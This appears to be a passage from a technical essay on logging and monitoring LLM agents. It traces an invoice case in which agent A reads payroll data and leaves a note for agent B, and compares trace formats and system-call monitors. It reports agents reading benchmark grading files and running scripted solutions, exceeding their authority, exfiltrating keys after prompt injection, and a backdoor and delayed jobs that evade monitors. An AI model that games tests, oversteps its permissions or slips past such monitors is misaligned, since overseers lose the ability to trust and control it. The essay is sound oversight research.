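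call_2  arguments: echo "Supplier 17 is paid into a private
                   person's account" > /shared/s17.txt
call_3  arguments: cat /shared/s17.txt
        result:    Supplier 17 is paid into a private person's account
```

The note now appears twice, as free text. An investigator who searches both traces for `/shared/s17.txt` can connect them, but no field marks the text as a message from A to B. OpenTelemetry's general tracing interface can link spans in different traces, but the software running B would have to know which span had written the file to add a link here.

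The payroll file and the permission are still missing. The log holds the command and its output, and neither mentions the file. If the company also captured A's instructions, they might include a sentence such as "use only the files in this folder", which a reader could compare with A's actions if the log recorded them. The generative-AI field list has no entry for a permission. TinyFish, a company that writes about agent infrastructure, similarly says of agent identity that a developer can see from the fields which software ran, but an auditor also wants to know who authorised it and under what limits.

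### The same case in the IETF draft

*AgentOps Observability for Failure Detection and Attribution* (Pei, 2026) comes closer to what the company needs, but it is an individual draft, not a standard. It expires on 22 January 2027 unless Pei updates it, and Pei does not claim that anyone has tested it between independent systems.

Each event must have nine fields, including an actor, a type, a session identifier and a status. The status can be "unknown". The draft names 21 event types. Some resemble OpenTelemetry's operations, such as `tool.call`, but others have no counterpart among the nine:

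- `agent.delegated` and `agent.returned`, when responsibility for work passes to another agent and back;
- `memory.read` and `memory.write`, for access to stored state;
- `verification.result`, for a check on intermediate or final work;
- `human.intervention`, for a person's decision or correction.

Here are the note and the permission, leaving out timestamps and several other required fields:

```
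{ "event_id": "a-14", "session_id": "payments-week-27",
  "actor": {"id": "agent-A", "kind": "agent"},
  "event_type": "memory.write", "status": "ok",
  "action": {"kind": "write", "output_ref": {"id": "note-s17"}} }

{ "event_id": "b-3", "session_id": "payments-week-27",
  "actor": {"id": "agent-B", "kind": "agent"},
  "event_type": "memory.read", "status": "ok",
  "parent_event_ids": ["a-14"],
  "action": {"kind": "read", "input_ref": {"id": "note-s17"}} }

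{ "assertion_event_id": "p-1", "session_id": "payments-week-27",
  "assertion_id": "payroll-access-permitted",
  "result": "unknown", "evidence_event_ids": ["a-9"] }
```

The note is now two linked records, a write and a read. An event in this model can have several parents, so B's later reordering could list both B's task and the note. The third record is an assertion, which in the draft holds the result of checking a rule. Its value can be "pass", "approaching", "violation" or "unknown". Here it is "unknown" because the evidence, event `a-9`, is only the command that ran the script.

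This listing is somewhat generous to the draft. To produce it, a library would have to recognise a shell command that writes to `/shared` as a memory write, although it is also a tool call, and detect that B's read came after event `a-14`. Pei also requires a shared session identifier for records that people use together, and a session normally covers one task. Both runs in the listing belong to a session called `payments-week-27`, but a company that gave each task its own session would have Monday's and Tuesday's runs in separate histories.

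The note doesn't count as delegation, because A gave B no work to do, so the draft's rules for tracing responsibility through delegation don't apply. The draft also has no named type for a program opening a file. A monitor could send a custom `file.open` event, and collectors (the programs that gather the records) would have to preserve it even if they didn't recognise the type.

### What the other formats name

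OpenInference has the opposite default from OpenTelemetry. OpenInference treats the prompt, the response and the tool arguments as the main content of a trace. Arize lists twelve kinds of span:

- `LLM`, `TOOL`, `AGENT` and `CHAIN`, the four most common;
- `RETRIEVER`, `EMBEDDING` and `RERANKER`, for search;
- `GUARDRAIL`, `EVALUATOR`, `PROMPT`, `DECISION` and `UNKNOWN`.

OpenInference names one kind of safety event, the `GUARDRAIL` span, though it concerns what the model writes. In OpenInference's example, the span covers a check for inappropriate language in a model's response, followed by a change to the response. The format would record A's script and note as two `TOOL` spans with their full commands. This would give an investigator much more to read than a default OpenTelemetry trace, but it would also copy a private person's details into the monitoring system.

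Inspect's log is the most useful of the five for recording permission. According to UK AISI's documentation, its approval event contains the proposed tool call, the name of the approver, an explanation and one of five decisions: approve, modify, reject, escalate or terminate. If the company had required approval for shell commands, the log would show who let A run `python reconcile.py`. It would not show that anyone had approved reading payroll data, because the approver would have seen only the command, not the files it would open.

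Inspect also has a sandbox event with the actions `exec`, `read_file` and `write_file`, but it records only Inspect's own requests to the sandbox. A script that Inspect starts with `exec` can open any number of files without producing a `read_file` entry. For shared state, UK AISI's *inspect_ai.util* describes a Store whose changes are logged automatically, but each sample (one attempt at one test item) has its own Store. The Store does not cover a directory that two agents use on different days.

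AgentTrace calls its three surfaces operational (method calls), cognitive (prompts and excerpts of reasoning) and contextual (outside systems such as databases, web services and files). AlSayyad and colleagues collect the contextual records by modifying common software libraries within the agent's own process while it runs. `reconcile.py` runs as a separate process, so its file access would presumably go unrecorded unless someone instrumented the script too.

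AgentTrace's operational records also contain summaries of arguments and results, but these might not preserve the text of a note. AgentTrace writes operational and cognitive records to local files and sends contextual records mainly to an OpenTelemetry system. An investigator who received only the local files would see agent A's reasoning and method calls but miss most of its interactions with the outside world.

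| Format | Script opens payroll file | A's note to B | Missing permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry, default | Absent | A tool call without its text | Absent |
| OpenTelemetry, content on | Absent | Free text in both traces | At most, free text in A's instructions |
| OpenInference | Absent | Free text in both traces | At most, free text in A's instructions |
| UK AISI's Inspect | Absent; one `exec` entry for the script | Free text in the tool events | A named event, if the company set up approvals, but only for the command |
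| AgentTrace, from AlSayyad and colleagues | Absent unless the script is instrumented | A summary, perhaps shortened | At most, free text in a prompt |
| Pei's draft | A custom event, if something monitors files | Named events, with a link if the software knows it | An assertion with the value "unknown" |

The second column is nearly empty because a format can only hold what software has captured. Wang's example is a gateway, a program through which a company routes its model calls. It records the calls that pass through it but misses local tools, retrieval and anything that bypasses it. Adding a field for file paths would not help the company if the only software writing to the log wraps the model.

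### What conversion loses

Companies often convert logs because their agents use one format and their monitoring system uses another. A converted log has the same limits as a summary. If the target format has no field for a detail, records that differed only in that detail can become identical.

Converting a trace to another format can turn a specific event into a generic one. LatticeFlow, which makes AI evaluation software, has a trace format with a `CustomEvent` type for anything the format doesn't yet model. Its documentation gives Inspect's sandbox and approval events as examples. The approver's decision may remain as data inside the custom event, but a dashboard that counts approvals by event type would show none.

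Sometimes a span loses its category altogether. Graphorin, a small agent library, can label its spans with OpenInference kinds. According to Graphorin's *openinference*, several span types have no clean equivalent and get no label, including those for connecting to an MCP server and listing its tools. A viewer that selects spans by kind would skip them. An agent acquires new tools by connecting to a server and listing its tools, so these steps may matter in an investigation. Developers can use a Graphorin function to check whether a given type has an equivalent.

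Exporting a record can also turn structured data into text. When AlSayyad and colleagues export a record to OpenTelemetry, simple values stay unchanged, structured values become strings where necessary, and objects of an unknown type become whatever string the software can produce. A permission record with separate fields for the file, the grantor and the expiry date might become one long string. A person could still read it, but a rule that compares expiry dates would have to parse it first.

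*Beyond Corrected Memory* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much depends on such details, using 450 purpose-built pairs of multi-agent runs with the same task rules. In one pair, both runs apply the same security repair, but a later step in one run undoes it. In 398 of the pairs, human annotators judged that one run complied with the rules and the other violated them. The researchers then removed one type of evidence from each pair, such as whether an agent had received a message, whether an action depended on it, or whether the actor had authorisation.

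Before the removal, 4 of the 398 pairs had identical records. Afterwards 328 did (82.4%), and restoring the evidence made 321 of those distinguishable again. For authorisation alone, 68 of 81 pairs became identical. Yu and colleagues built the pairs so that the verdict depended on the evidence they removed, so these figures don't estimate how often ordinary conversion hides a violation. They do show that a record can keep the messages and actions but lose the fact that decides the case. The invoice log would lose such a fact if a converter kept A's note and B's new payment order but dropped the link between them.

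### Keeping "unknown" separate from "none"

The worst result of converting a log is missing data that gets mistaken for a measurement. Suppose the company's monitoring system has a column for files opened outside the task folder. A's log has no such field, so the converter leaves the column empty, and the weekly report counts the empty cells as zero.

The remedy is a capability report, a list of the fields that each source could have supplied. For A's run on Monday, with OpenTelemetry's opt-in fields on, part of it would be:

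| Field | Could the source supply it? | Value for Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Commands through the shell tool | Yes | 2 |
| Tool calls that ended in an error | Yes | None |
| Files that those commands opened | No | Unknown |
| Who permitted each file access | No | Unknown |

A converter should preserve both the "none" in the second row and the "unknown" in the third, because "none" is a recorded result and "unknown" means the information is missing. Any total that includes an unknown value should be labeled as including one.

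Parts of a capability report exist already. OpenTelemetry's new repository has a compliance matrix and support reports for its Python reference software. Pei allows "unknown" as the status of an event and as the result of a check. These describe what software or a format can do in general, but a capability report must also be true of the particular run. For example, a file monitor that crashed at noon can't record the afternoon's file accesses. Yu and colleagues therefore include coverage records, which state which channels a log captured and when. They also warn that knowing when logging stopped doesn't establish that the log caught everything before then.

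Yu and colleagues require more evidence to conclude that an agent failed to act than to conclude that it acted. If an agent has to cancel an order after losing approval for it, one valid cancellation in the log shows that it did so, even if other parts of the log have gaps. A reviewer can conclude that it never cancelled only if the log fully covers every channel through which it could have done so. Otherwise, the verdict is "undetermined". When annotators applied such verdicts to 360 ordinary agent trajectories, they found a violation in 43 and no violation in 288, and could not determine the other 29. Counting those 29 as compliant would overstate what the logs show.

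If nobody has to act on the gaps, there is a real risk that a company will fill its reports with "unknown" and never commit itself to anything. But an auditor can at least ask why the permissions are unknown for the third month in a row, which nobody would think to ask if the reports showed a zero.

### A common schema or raw records

The main arguments for a common schema are that it makes logs easier to compare and lets people share tools. If every agent framework has its own name for a tool call, each monitoring program needs a translation for each framework, and a rule written for one agent won't run on another's logs. Greptime notes that with shared names, any compatible viewer can draw the same tree. An auditor could also compare two companies' figures without first learning each company's own terms.

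This works less well for safety than for performance. Nearly every OpenTelemetry trace can yield durations and error counts, since these don't require content. Detecting most of the failures in the earlier table requires the opt-in fields or fields that don't exist. Two companies could truthfully tell an auditor that they follow OpenTelemetry while only one of them keeps the commands its agents ran. Wang distinguishes the ability to move data between systems from agreement on what the data means. An auditor also needs the data to have been logged.

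The argument for keeping raw records is that designers choose categories before they know which failures will occur. An unforeseen act is logged under the nearest existing name, as A's note was under `execute_tool`, and becomes an unclassified failure. But raw records are large, sensitive and slow to search. OpenTelemetry dropped its separate message events partly because engineers found them painful to work with. Even a raw trajectory does not include the payroll file.

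Extensible schemas are a compromise. Pei's rule that collectors must preserve unknown event types lets a company add `file.open` without waiting for approval. But if every company invents its own extensions, logs again become harder to compare, and the extensions end up as the custom events that dashboards ignore.

For most companies, it is probably sensible to store the original content separately and use common fields as an index to it. OpenTelemetry already has an option for this. Pei's draft adds a hash, a short code calculated from the content, so that readers can check whether the stored text has changed since the entry was written. Engineers could work from the spans, and an investigator with permission could open the note. The company would still need to install something that observes the script, because neither the index nor the stored text would contain the path of the payroll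 file.

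## Choosing the smallest action the log will record

To find the payroll file in its records, the company has to install something that observes the script, and then decide how closely to observe it. The smallest event in a log can be a whole run, a tool call, a function call inside a program's code, or a system call. Monday's run would look like this at each size:

| Smallest event | What the log would contain | Runs that would look the same |
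|---|---|---|
| Whole run | "Passed" | All runs that end with a correct list |
| Tool call | `python reconcile.py` and its output; the command that wrote the note | Runs in which the script opened other files but printed the same lines |
| Function call | `load_names("payroll.csv")`, if a developer had added logging to the script | Runs that differ only in code without such logging |
| System call | Python opened `payroll.csv` and 60 other files; the shell opened `/shared/s17.txt` for writing | Runs with different instructions, permissions or note text |

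It is tempting to conclude that the system call is the safest choice because it is the smallest. That would be right if the larger events could always be worked out from the smaller ones. Log $L_1$ contains all the information in log $L_2$ if there is a function $g$ such that

$$L_2(x) = g(L_1(x)) \quad \text{for every run } x.$$

Any failure visible in $L_2$ is then visible in $L_1$ too. But this relation doesn't hold between system calls and tool calls in either direction. Suppose the finance manager authorizes A to use payroll data one week but not the next. The script opens the same files both times, so the system calls match, although A exceeded its authority in only one of the runs. With a log of tool calls that included A's instructions, a reader could tell the two runs apart.

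### Observing the agent from outside

AgentSpy, the monitoring system that Bühler and colleagues built, runs an agent in a small virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Linux's audit system logs the system calls of the agent and of every process it starts, and a network monitor supplies the names of the hosts they contact. Recording begins after setup and stops before the results are copied out, so installing software during setup doesn't count as the agent's behaviour.

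Even here, somebody had to choose the smallest action to record. The log leaves out frequent calls that don't name a file, program or host, including most calls on a file that is already open. It therefore records that a process opened a file, but not how much the process read.

This is still far more than a trajectory contains. In the citation-checking attack described earlier, private keys were read and uploaded within what the trajectory showed as one successful tool call. In a harmless run of the same task, an agent wrote a few lines of code to look up seven titles in Crossref, a registry of publications. The trajectory records this as one action, while the system calls show 35 connections.

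To compare runs, AgentSpy turns each log into a star graph. The centre stands for the whole run, including every process the agent started. Around it are the commands, files and hosts that the run used, and each line from the centre carries a type of action and a count. Part of the graph for Monday's run might be:

```
Monday's run
├── runs     python             1
├── reads    reconcile.py       1
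├── reads    payroll.csv        1
└── writes   /shared/s17.txt    1
```

Bühler and colleagues chose this shape over a tree of processes because process IDs change from run to run, while files and hosts keep their names. A difference between two graphs therefore points to a particular file or host.

They measure similarity separately for commands, files and hosts. For any one of these types, let $p_r$ be the share of the first run's actions that involve resource $r$, and let $q_r$ be the same share for the second run. The similarity of the two runs is then

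$$s = \frac{\sum_r \min(p_r, q_r)}{\sum_r \max(p_r, q_r)}.$$

In their example, one run contacts Crossref 10 times and OpenAlex, another catalogue, twice. Another run contacts them 20 times and 4 times. The shares are 5/6 and 1/6 in both, so the similarity is 1. If a run divided its contacts equally between the two hosts, its similarity to either of these would be

$$\frac{1/2 + 1/6}{5/6 + 1/2} = \frac{2/3}{4/3} = 0.5.$$

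AgentSpy averages the scores for commands, files and hosts to get one score for a pair of runs. For a larger set of runs, it averages the scores of every pair.

### What the star graphs revealed

Bühler and colleagues tested this on 77 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark whose tasks come with "skills", which are folders of instructions and scripts from developers. Three models ran every task three times in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. There is no true measure of how similar two runs are, so the researchers used whether runs shared a task as a proxy. They compared sets of three runs of the same task with sets in which one or two runs came from a different task. Runs in the same-task sets were more similar to each other in 92.2% of the comparisons.

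This was a fairly easy test, because the other task was always the one whose skills were least like the original's. It shows that star graphs can distinguish between tasks, but does not show that they can distinguish authorised from unauthorised behaviour. Suppose Monday's run opened 61 files once each, and a clean run opened the same files except for the payroll file. Their file similarity would be 60/62, or about 0.97. The payroll file would appear in the graph, but the score would give little reason to look for it.

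The researchers learned more by reading the reports. There were 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed the tests, and two of the researchers inspected each one:

| What they found in at least one of the three runs | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Activity unrelated to the task | 16 | 18% |
| Reading the benchmark's grading files (a subset of the row above) | 6 | 7% |
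| A result reached without the developers' guidance | 15 | 17% |

One run out of three was enough to flag a combination, so the shares are not rates per run. All six cases of reading the grading files came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In two combinations, also with DeepSeek, the agent ran the benchmark's scripted solution instead of solving the task.

The two inspectors disagreed on only two of the 88 combinations, but their category of unrelated activity is broad. In one flagged run, the agent searched the web with DuckDuckGo while checking whether citations were real. The task hadn't asked for a web search, but I doubt many people would call it unrelated. When the purpose of a run was unclear, the inspectors went back to the trajectory.

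AgentSpy's security rules test one system call at a time, for example whether it opens a private key. They caught every attack the agent carried out in four of the five categories: stealing data, destroying data, overloading the machine and running malware. They raised no alerts in the 32 runs without harmful behaviour. They missed the fifth category, the backdoor, which was the change to Git's settings described earlier. That change would have caused harm only if the agent had later sent code to the new address. Logging smaller events wouldn't have helped, because the change already looked like an ordinary write to a permitted file. Catching it takes a rule about what that setting does and whether the task needed the change.

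### What system calls leave out

System calls show which files, programs and hosts an agent used, but not why it used them or who allowed it. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives a sample audit entry for a single tool call that includes the session, the step of the agent's plan, a fingerprint of the user's request and the permission token for the call. The operating system has none of this information when Python opens a file. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) adds that a record of a tool call should show whether the arguments came from authorised sources and which later steps used the output.

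Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, recorded the same agent run at both levels. A script the agent had started wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated program later read the file. Langfuse, a tool that traces agent software, recorded the prompts and model calls but none of the file operations. The researchers' own monitor, which works in the kernel (the core of the operating system), recorded the file operations and linked the later reader to the agent, but had no access to the prompts. The researchers designed the scenario with a known answer, so it shows what each level can record, not how often a monitor would catch a real failure.

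The star graph loses more information than the raw system calls do, because it omits the order of events and the process responsible for each. If A had written its note before the script opened the payroll file, the note couldn't have contained anything from that file, but the graph would be the same. The raw entries include the time and process for each event, so an investigator can recover these details if the company keeps the entries.

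Observing the kernel does not guarantee a complete record either. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor misses some ways of reading and writing files, such as mapping a file directly into a program's memory. It also records only operations that succeed, which keeps false links out of its graph but would leave out a refused attempt to open payroll data. Other monitors record too much. The command shell described in *Flowsh* (2026) tracks where an agent's data comes from. It counts every opening of a file for reading as a read of the whole file, even if the program reads nothing. If the recording fails, it treats every file as one the command may have read. That is a sensible default for blocking leaks, but it would inflate a count of unauthorised reads.

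### Joining the levels

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies and finds that most logging systems run inside the agent software. More systems record inputs and outputs than permissions or reasoning. Systems that run outside the agent software record activity that it misses, but connecting that activity to what the agent was doing takes extra work. Few systems combine the two approaches.

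AgentSight is an attempt to combine them, described by Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that lets small, checked programs run inside the kernel. One set of these programs copies the agent's messages to and from the model at the point where the machine encrypts or decrypts them. Another set records system calls. AgentSight then looks for three kinds of connection between a model's response and a system call:

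- **Process lineage:** the process that made the call descends from the agent's process.
- **Timing:** the call came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the response.
- **Matching arguments:** a file name, web address or command in the response also appears in the call.

On Monday, the model's response contained `python reconcile.py`, and a process with that command started moments later, so all three connections would hold. When the script opened the payroll file, only lineage would be certain to hold, because the model had never named the file and a slow script might open it after the window had closed. A reviewer could still see that a command the model asked for had led to the payroll file, and that the file's name was not in the response.

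In a case study by Zheng and colleagues, a web page with hidden instructions led an agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and a second language model read those 37 and flagged an attack. Zheng and colleagues don't report how often the links or the verdicts are wrong.

The method has trouble with delays. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, give the example of an agent that leaves behind a scheduled job, which the operating system starts an hour after the agent has exited. The job doesn't descend from the agent's process, and it starts long after the time window has closed. A's note has the same problem, because B reads it on Tuesday in a separate run.

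AgentLoupe deals with this by labeling files and network connections. It gives each exchange with the model a label, which passes to any process that results from the exchange and to any file that process writes. When another process later opens the file, the monitor can trace the file back to the exchange. If B already has its own label, AgentLoupe keeps the two labels separate and records a link between them. In the invoice case, this should connect B's reading of `/shared/s17.txt` to the exchange in which A decided to write it.

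Bao and colleagues traced two such delayed attacks, but they haven't measured how many links their labels miss or wrongly add. If every process that touches a labelled file passes the label on, much of the machine may soon appear to depend on one agent. A link also shows only that B opened the note, and B might have ignored it.

### Tracing an incident to a line of code

A log of system calls can show that the script opened the payroll file and printed some names, but not that the names came from that file. To establish that, an investigator needs to follow the data through the function calls in the program's own code.

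*Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) traces incidents back to their causes, mostly without a log of function calls. Developers often leave such logs incomplete because they can't predict which calls will matter, or switch them off because of overhead and privacy. In one incident, GPT-Researcher wrote a report containing false information. Using the application's trajectory log, an analyst could rule out that the model had made the information up or that it came from manipulated web pages. The remaining explanation was a poisoned document in the application's knowledge base. But the log recorded activities such as planning research, not the function calls that carried them out. The source code contained 1,895 calls that might have let the false content in, and the log only narrowed these to 1,518.

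The researchers' tool, Origin, sorts the application's functions by what they handle, such as outside sources, stored memory or prompt assembly, and works out how data can flow between them. An analyst can ask, for example, whether data from stored documents can reach a prompt, and then follow particular variables through the code that the query hasn't ruled out. In all eight incidents the researchers studied, across five applications, an analyst using Origin identified the one call through which the malicious content had entered.

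For GPT-Researcher, that call was `loader.load()`, which reads documents in several formats. Finding the call identifies the poisoned document only if the application also logged the call's input. If it didn't, tracing the incident through source code can't recover the input, but it can show developers which call to log as a separate event in future.

These were the researchers' own case studies. Origin is also meant only for applications whose code fixes the order of steps, which excludes agents such as A and B, in which the model chooses each next step. A similar analysis could still be useful on `reconcile.py`, whose code is fixed, to show that the names it printed came from payroll.

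### Whether a read is an event

Many benchmarks ignore reads when they judge an agent. Meta's platform for building test environments, described in *ARE* (2025), labels each tool as a read or a write. It logs both, but its checker compares only the writes with a correct sequence, because an agent can look things up in many ways and still make the right changes. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark built on the platform, allows unlimited reads without penalty.

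Checking each write works well for scoring task success. The checker matched human labels on 98% of 450 runs, compared with 72% for a language model given the agent's actions and the same criteria. Unlike τ-bench, which compares final states, the checker can also distinguish an agent that puts a calendar entry in the wrong place and then corrects it from one that gets it right the first time.

Bühler and colleagues treat reads as behaviour, because an agent that reads a private key changes nothing but may still have broken a rule. Both positions are reasonable, since one concerns scoring a task and the other enforcing a prohibition. But it would be a mistake to let the scoring rule decide what goes into the log. ARE's log keeps the reads, so somebody could check them later for private data, which would be impossible if it contained only changes.

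It makes sense to record reads broadly but raise alerts only for those that touch protected data. Sixty of the 61 files in the invoice case were harmless, and an agent that checks several sources before acting may be safer than one that doesn't.

Labelling tools in advance also has limits. It works for a tool such as `search_emails`, but A's shell tool can read, write or do both in one command. Some apparent reads also send information out. For example, a web search leaves the agent's files unchanged but sends the search terms to another company.

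### Costs in time, volume and privacy

The slowdown from recording system calls seems modest in the tests so far. Zheng and colleagues measured an average of 2.9% over three coding tasks, and Cui and colleagues measured between 0.2% and 3.5%. Bao and colleagues, who also track labels, found up to 8%. Bühler and colleagues found no significant difference, but their runs varied so much that ten runs with monitoring and ten without could have detected only a large effect. The median run was faster with monitoring on in 8 of their 12 comparisons, which must have been chance.

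The time needed to process each event depends on its fields. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) reports tests in which finding a file's path took about 169 nanoseconds, or 70% of the time spent processing one event. The monitor in *Flowsh* saves this time by recording the file's internal number instead. A reviewer then needs a way to turn the number back into a name, because `payroll.csv` is much easier to notice than a number.

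Older security guidance treats recording every file access as exceptional. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the US government's catalogue of security measures, says in the wording reproduced by STIGViewer that organisations may want the ability to log every file access but switch it on only in specific circumstances. It cites the potential burden on performance, which the California Department of General Services' *AUDITABLE EVENTS* calls "extreme".

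The newer measurements weaken that argument for machines that run agents, though they come from small tests rather than busy company servers. Switching on detailed logging only after something looks wrong also leaves the first failure unrecorded. The volume of events to store and search is still a problem. AgentSight kept 3,153 events from a team of six coding agents even after merging related ones.

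Smaller events aren't necessarily worse for privacy. A record of system calls may contain the path of the payroll file but none of the names in it, whereas the trajectory contains whatever the script printed. AgentSight is more intrusive because it copies whole prompts and responses. Logs of function calls can also be intrusive if they include the values passed between functions.

### A rule for choosing

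For each failure that matters, the company can describe a run that contains it and the most similar harmless run that could occur. It should then record the largest event at which the two runs differ. This is the visibility condition, applied to the hardest case the company can think of, and it gives different answers for different failures:

- **The list of invoices is wrong.** The two runs differ in their results, so a check on the whole run is enough.
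- **The script takes names from payroll instead of bank statements.** The tool calls can be identical, so the company needs to record which files each process opens.
- **A uses payroll data without clearance.** The files can be identical, so the company needs A's permissions as well as the file record.
- **A's note passes on a payroll fact instead of a harmless one.** The paths can be identical, so the company needs the text of the note and a record of where the fact came from.

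When seeing a failure requires records at two levels, the entries should share an identifier so that a reviewer can trace the payroll file to the command that led to it. Having two records also helps reviewers estimate what is missing from both.

The rule doesn't require every log to record system calls. If an agent can only use a tool such as `get_booking`, whose code only fetches the booking named in the call, the tool call already identifies the data. System calls become important once an agent can run a shell command or a script, because the tool call then no longer determines what happens.

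For A and B, I would record the full text of tool calls, the permissions in force, and the files and hosts that every process uses, including attempts that were refused. Ordinary library files can be hidden when someone reads the log. Leaving them out of the recording would save space, but if the list of harmless files were wrong, the missing records could not be recovered. I would log function calls only after an incident shows which ones are worth recording.

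If that is too much or too sensitive to store, the company can instead use a sandbox without the payroll file. It would still need the text of A's notes, because the agents can't do their work unless the sandbox leaves the shared store open.

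## Deciding who counts as an actor

When `reconcile.py` opened the payroll file, the operating system would have recorded a process number and an account, say `finance-bot`. The trajectory would credit agent A with running the script. The auditor might care more about the clerk who started A's run, or the employee who left the script in the folder. All of these answers can be true at once, but some failures show up only in a log that identifies one particular kind of actor:

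| Actor | A failure that needs this actor in the log |
|---|---|
| User | A clerk without payroll clearance gets payroll data through an agent that may fetch it for other people |
| Deploying organisation | One company's agent passes a customer's file to another company's agent on a platform they share |
| Model version | After a model update, agents in every department stop asking for confirmation |
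| Agent (a fixed set of instructions and tools) | The invoice checker opens payroll once in every weekly run, which looks like a one-off slip in each |
| Run | An agent uses on Tuesday an approval that a manager gave only for Monday's run |
| Sub-agent (one that another agent starts for part of its task) | A helper meant only for web searches makes a payment with its parent's permissions |
| Process | A script opens a file that the agent never named |
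| Account | Someone uses the agent's password at night, when no run is in progress |
| Group of runs | Ten runs each make a payment just below the limit that requires a manager's approval |

Two executions can contain the same acts and differ only in who performed or authorised them, so the visibility condition applies to actors as well as file paths. Pei's draft event model allows eight kinds of actor: human, agent, orchestrator, model, tool, verifier, environment and other. Accounts, processes, organisations and groups would have to go under "other" or into extra fields. The draft requires an actor's identifier to stay the same within a session, but not across sessions. The invoice checker could therefore have a new identifier every week, which would hide the repeated slip in the fourth row.

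### How a record loses track of who acted

The simplest way for several actors to look like one in a log is a shared credential, which also played a part in the OpenAI incidents of 2026. If A, B and a nightly backup program all log in as `finance-bot`, the file server's own record doesn't show which of them did what.

When an agent works under a person's account, the log attributes the agent's actions to that person. If an agent opens payroll under a clerk's account, for example, the log shows the clerk opening it. Even when every agent has its own valid credentials, the log can fail to connect a call to the human request behind it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this an "authenticated-but-unattributed call". A request might pass from an orchestrator (an agent that hands out work) to a sub-agent and then to a tool, with a correct identity check at each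 step but no record of the whole chain. The paper describes this as more dangerous than a call with no credentials, because nothing about it looks wrong.

Summaries also leave out actors. *SARC* (2026) points out that if a parent agent starts three helpers and the log records only "the agent decided X", a reader can no longer tell whether the parent made the decision itself or delegated it.

Conversely, a context reset can split one actor into several. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long task the software may summarise the work so far and continue in a new session. If the log treats each session as a separate agent, the session that read the payroll file and the session that wrote the note may appear unrelated.

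*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) defines a delegation as a lasting authorisation that a person or service gives to an agent. It proves that investigators can't, in general, work out afterwards from times and trace links which events belong to the same delegation. In one example, the same user and agent produce five events close together in time, three in a document store and two in the chat program Slack, each with its own trace. Grouping the events by time gives one delegation, grouping by tool gives two, and grouping by trace gives five.

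If no field in a log depends on the delegation, its events can be assigned to delegations in different ways without changing the log, so the log can't show which assignment is correct. This is close to a truism, but it means that ordinary traces can't prove who authorised what. In practice, timing may still make one assignment much more likely.

Mishra and Sharad also simulated workloads designed to be difficult. In one workflow, the median delegation consisted of 35 causally unconnected pieces. The narrowest of three baseline methods recovered a median of 6% of a delegation's events. The two broader methods typically recovered all of them, but scored 169 and 1,543 on a measure of ambiguity whose best value is 1.

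### Fields that keep actors apart

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes two things that a record needs: identity binding, which establishes who acts on whose behalf, and delegation, which limits the authority passed to each agent. A session identifier supplies neither, because sub-agents and retries often get their own sessions. Mishra and Sharad instead attach to every event a delegation identifier, the parent delegation, the principal (the person or service whose authority the agent uses), the agent and the specific agent instance.

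The record also needs the authority that each party had at the time. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) represents the principal as an ordered chain, from the person who made the request to the agent that acts. If $C_i$ is the set of things that party $i$ could do when it delegated, or when it acted in the case of the last party, the action must fall within

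$$C_{\text{effective}} = C_0 \cap C_1 \cap \dots \cap C_n .$$

Suppose an accounts clerk may read invoices and payments and write to the shared store. The clerk started A's run and gave A access to only the task folder and the shared store, so the intersection is those two locations. The account `finance-bot` has technical access to payroll, but that does not authorise reading it. If the company clears the clerk for payroll on Wednesday, Monday's payroll reading is still unauthorised, because the chain preserves Monday's permissions.

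For the two runs, the fields might look like this:

| Field | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and run | invoice-checker, run A-31 | payment-planner, run B-12 |
| Principal | Accounts clerk | Finance manager |
| Delegation | d-7 | d-8 |
| Parent delegation | None | None |
| Authority granted | Read the task folder; write to the shared store | Read the shared store; set the order of payments |
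| Account | `finance-bot` | `finance-bot` |
| Process | `python`, which opened payroll | `cat`, which opened the note |

An investigator could now tell which run opened payroll despite the shared account, whom A was working for, and that the grant did not cover the file. If A had started a sub-agent, the sub-agent's delegation would have d-7 as its parent. The two "none" entries show that the note passed between two separate chains of authority. Where delegation data is missing, Mishra and Sharad require the label "unbound" or "unknown" instead.

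Their gateway attaches these fields only to tool calls, so the company would still have to trace the script's file access back to run A-31 through the process that A started.

*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes also recording which results an agent combined, because pieces of information that are permitted separately may together reveal something the recipient had no right to see. These log fields may not be enough when delegation crosses company boundaries. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no protocol can prove cryptographically which human authorised an action three or four delegations down the chain, and no standard makes different companies' logs consistent.

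### Who is responsible for delegated work

Even a complete record of who did what leaves open who is responsible for the result. Pei defines the root cause as the earliest decisive event that introduced a defect without which the failure would not have occurred. The draft then offers rules for work that passes between agents:

- If an executor faithfully carries out a defective instruction, the main candidates are the agent that gave the instruction and the event of giving it.
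- If the executor departs from a valid instruction or adds a new defect, the executor is responsible.
- A verifier, which checks other agents' work, is not the root cause when it exposes a defect. If it misses a detectable one, it can be a contributing factor.
- If the requirements contradict themselves or the environment fails beyond recovery, the responsible actor can be something other than an agent.

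Suppose a planning agent tells A to check supplier names against payroll, and A does so. Under the first rule, the planner is responsible, and A's reading of the file is "propagation", a step that carries an existing defect forward. This helps with repairs, because if only A were fixed, the planner could still send the same instruction to another agent.

The rule is less helpful to a company that wants to claim its agents stay within their authority. Under the earlier definition of authority, A's reading is a breach no matter who caused it, and an agent that obeys every improper instruction is dangerous whoever writes them. The draft's diagnosis record can list A as a contributing actor, but only in an optional field.

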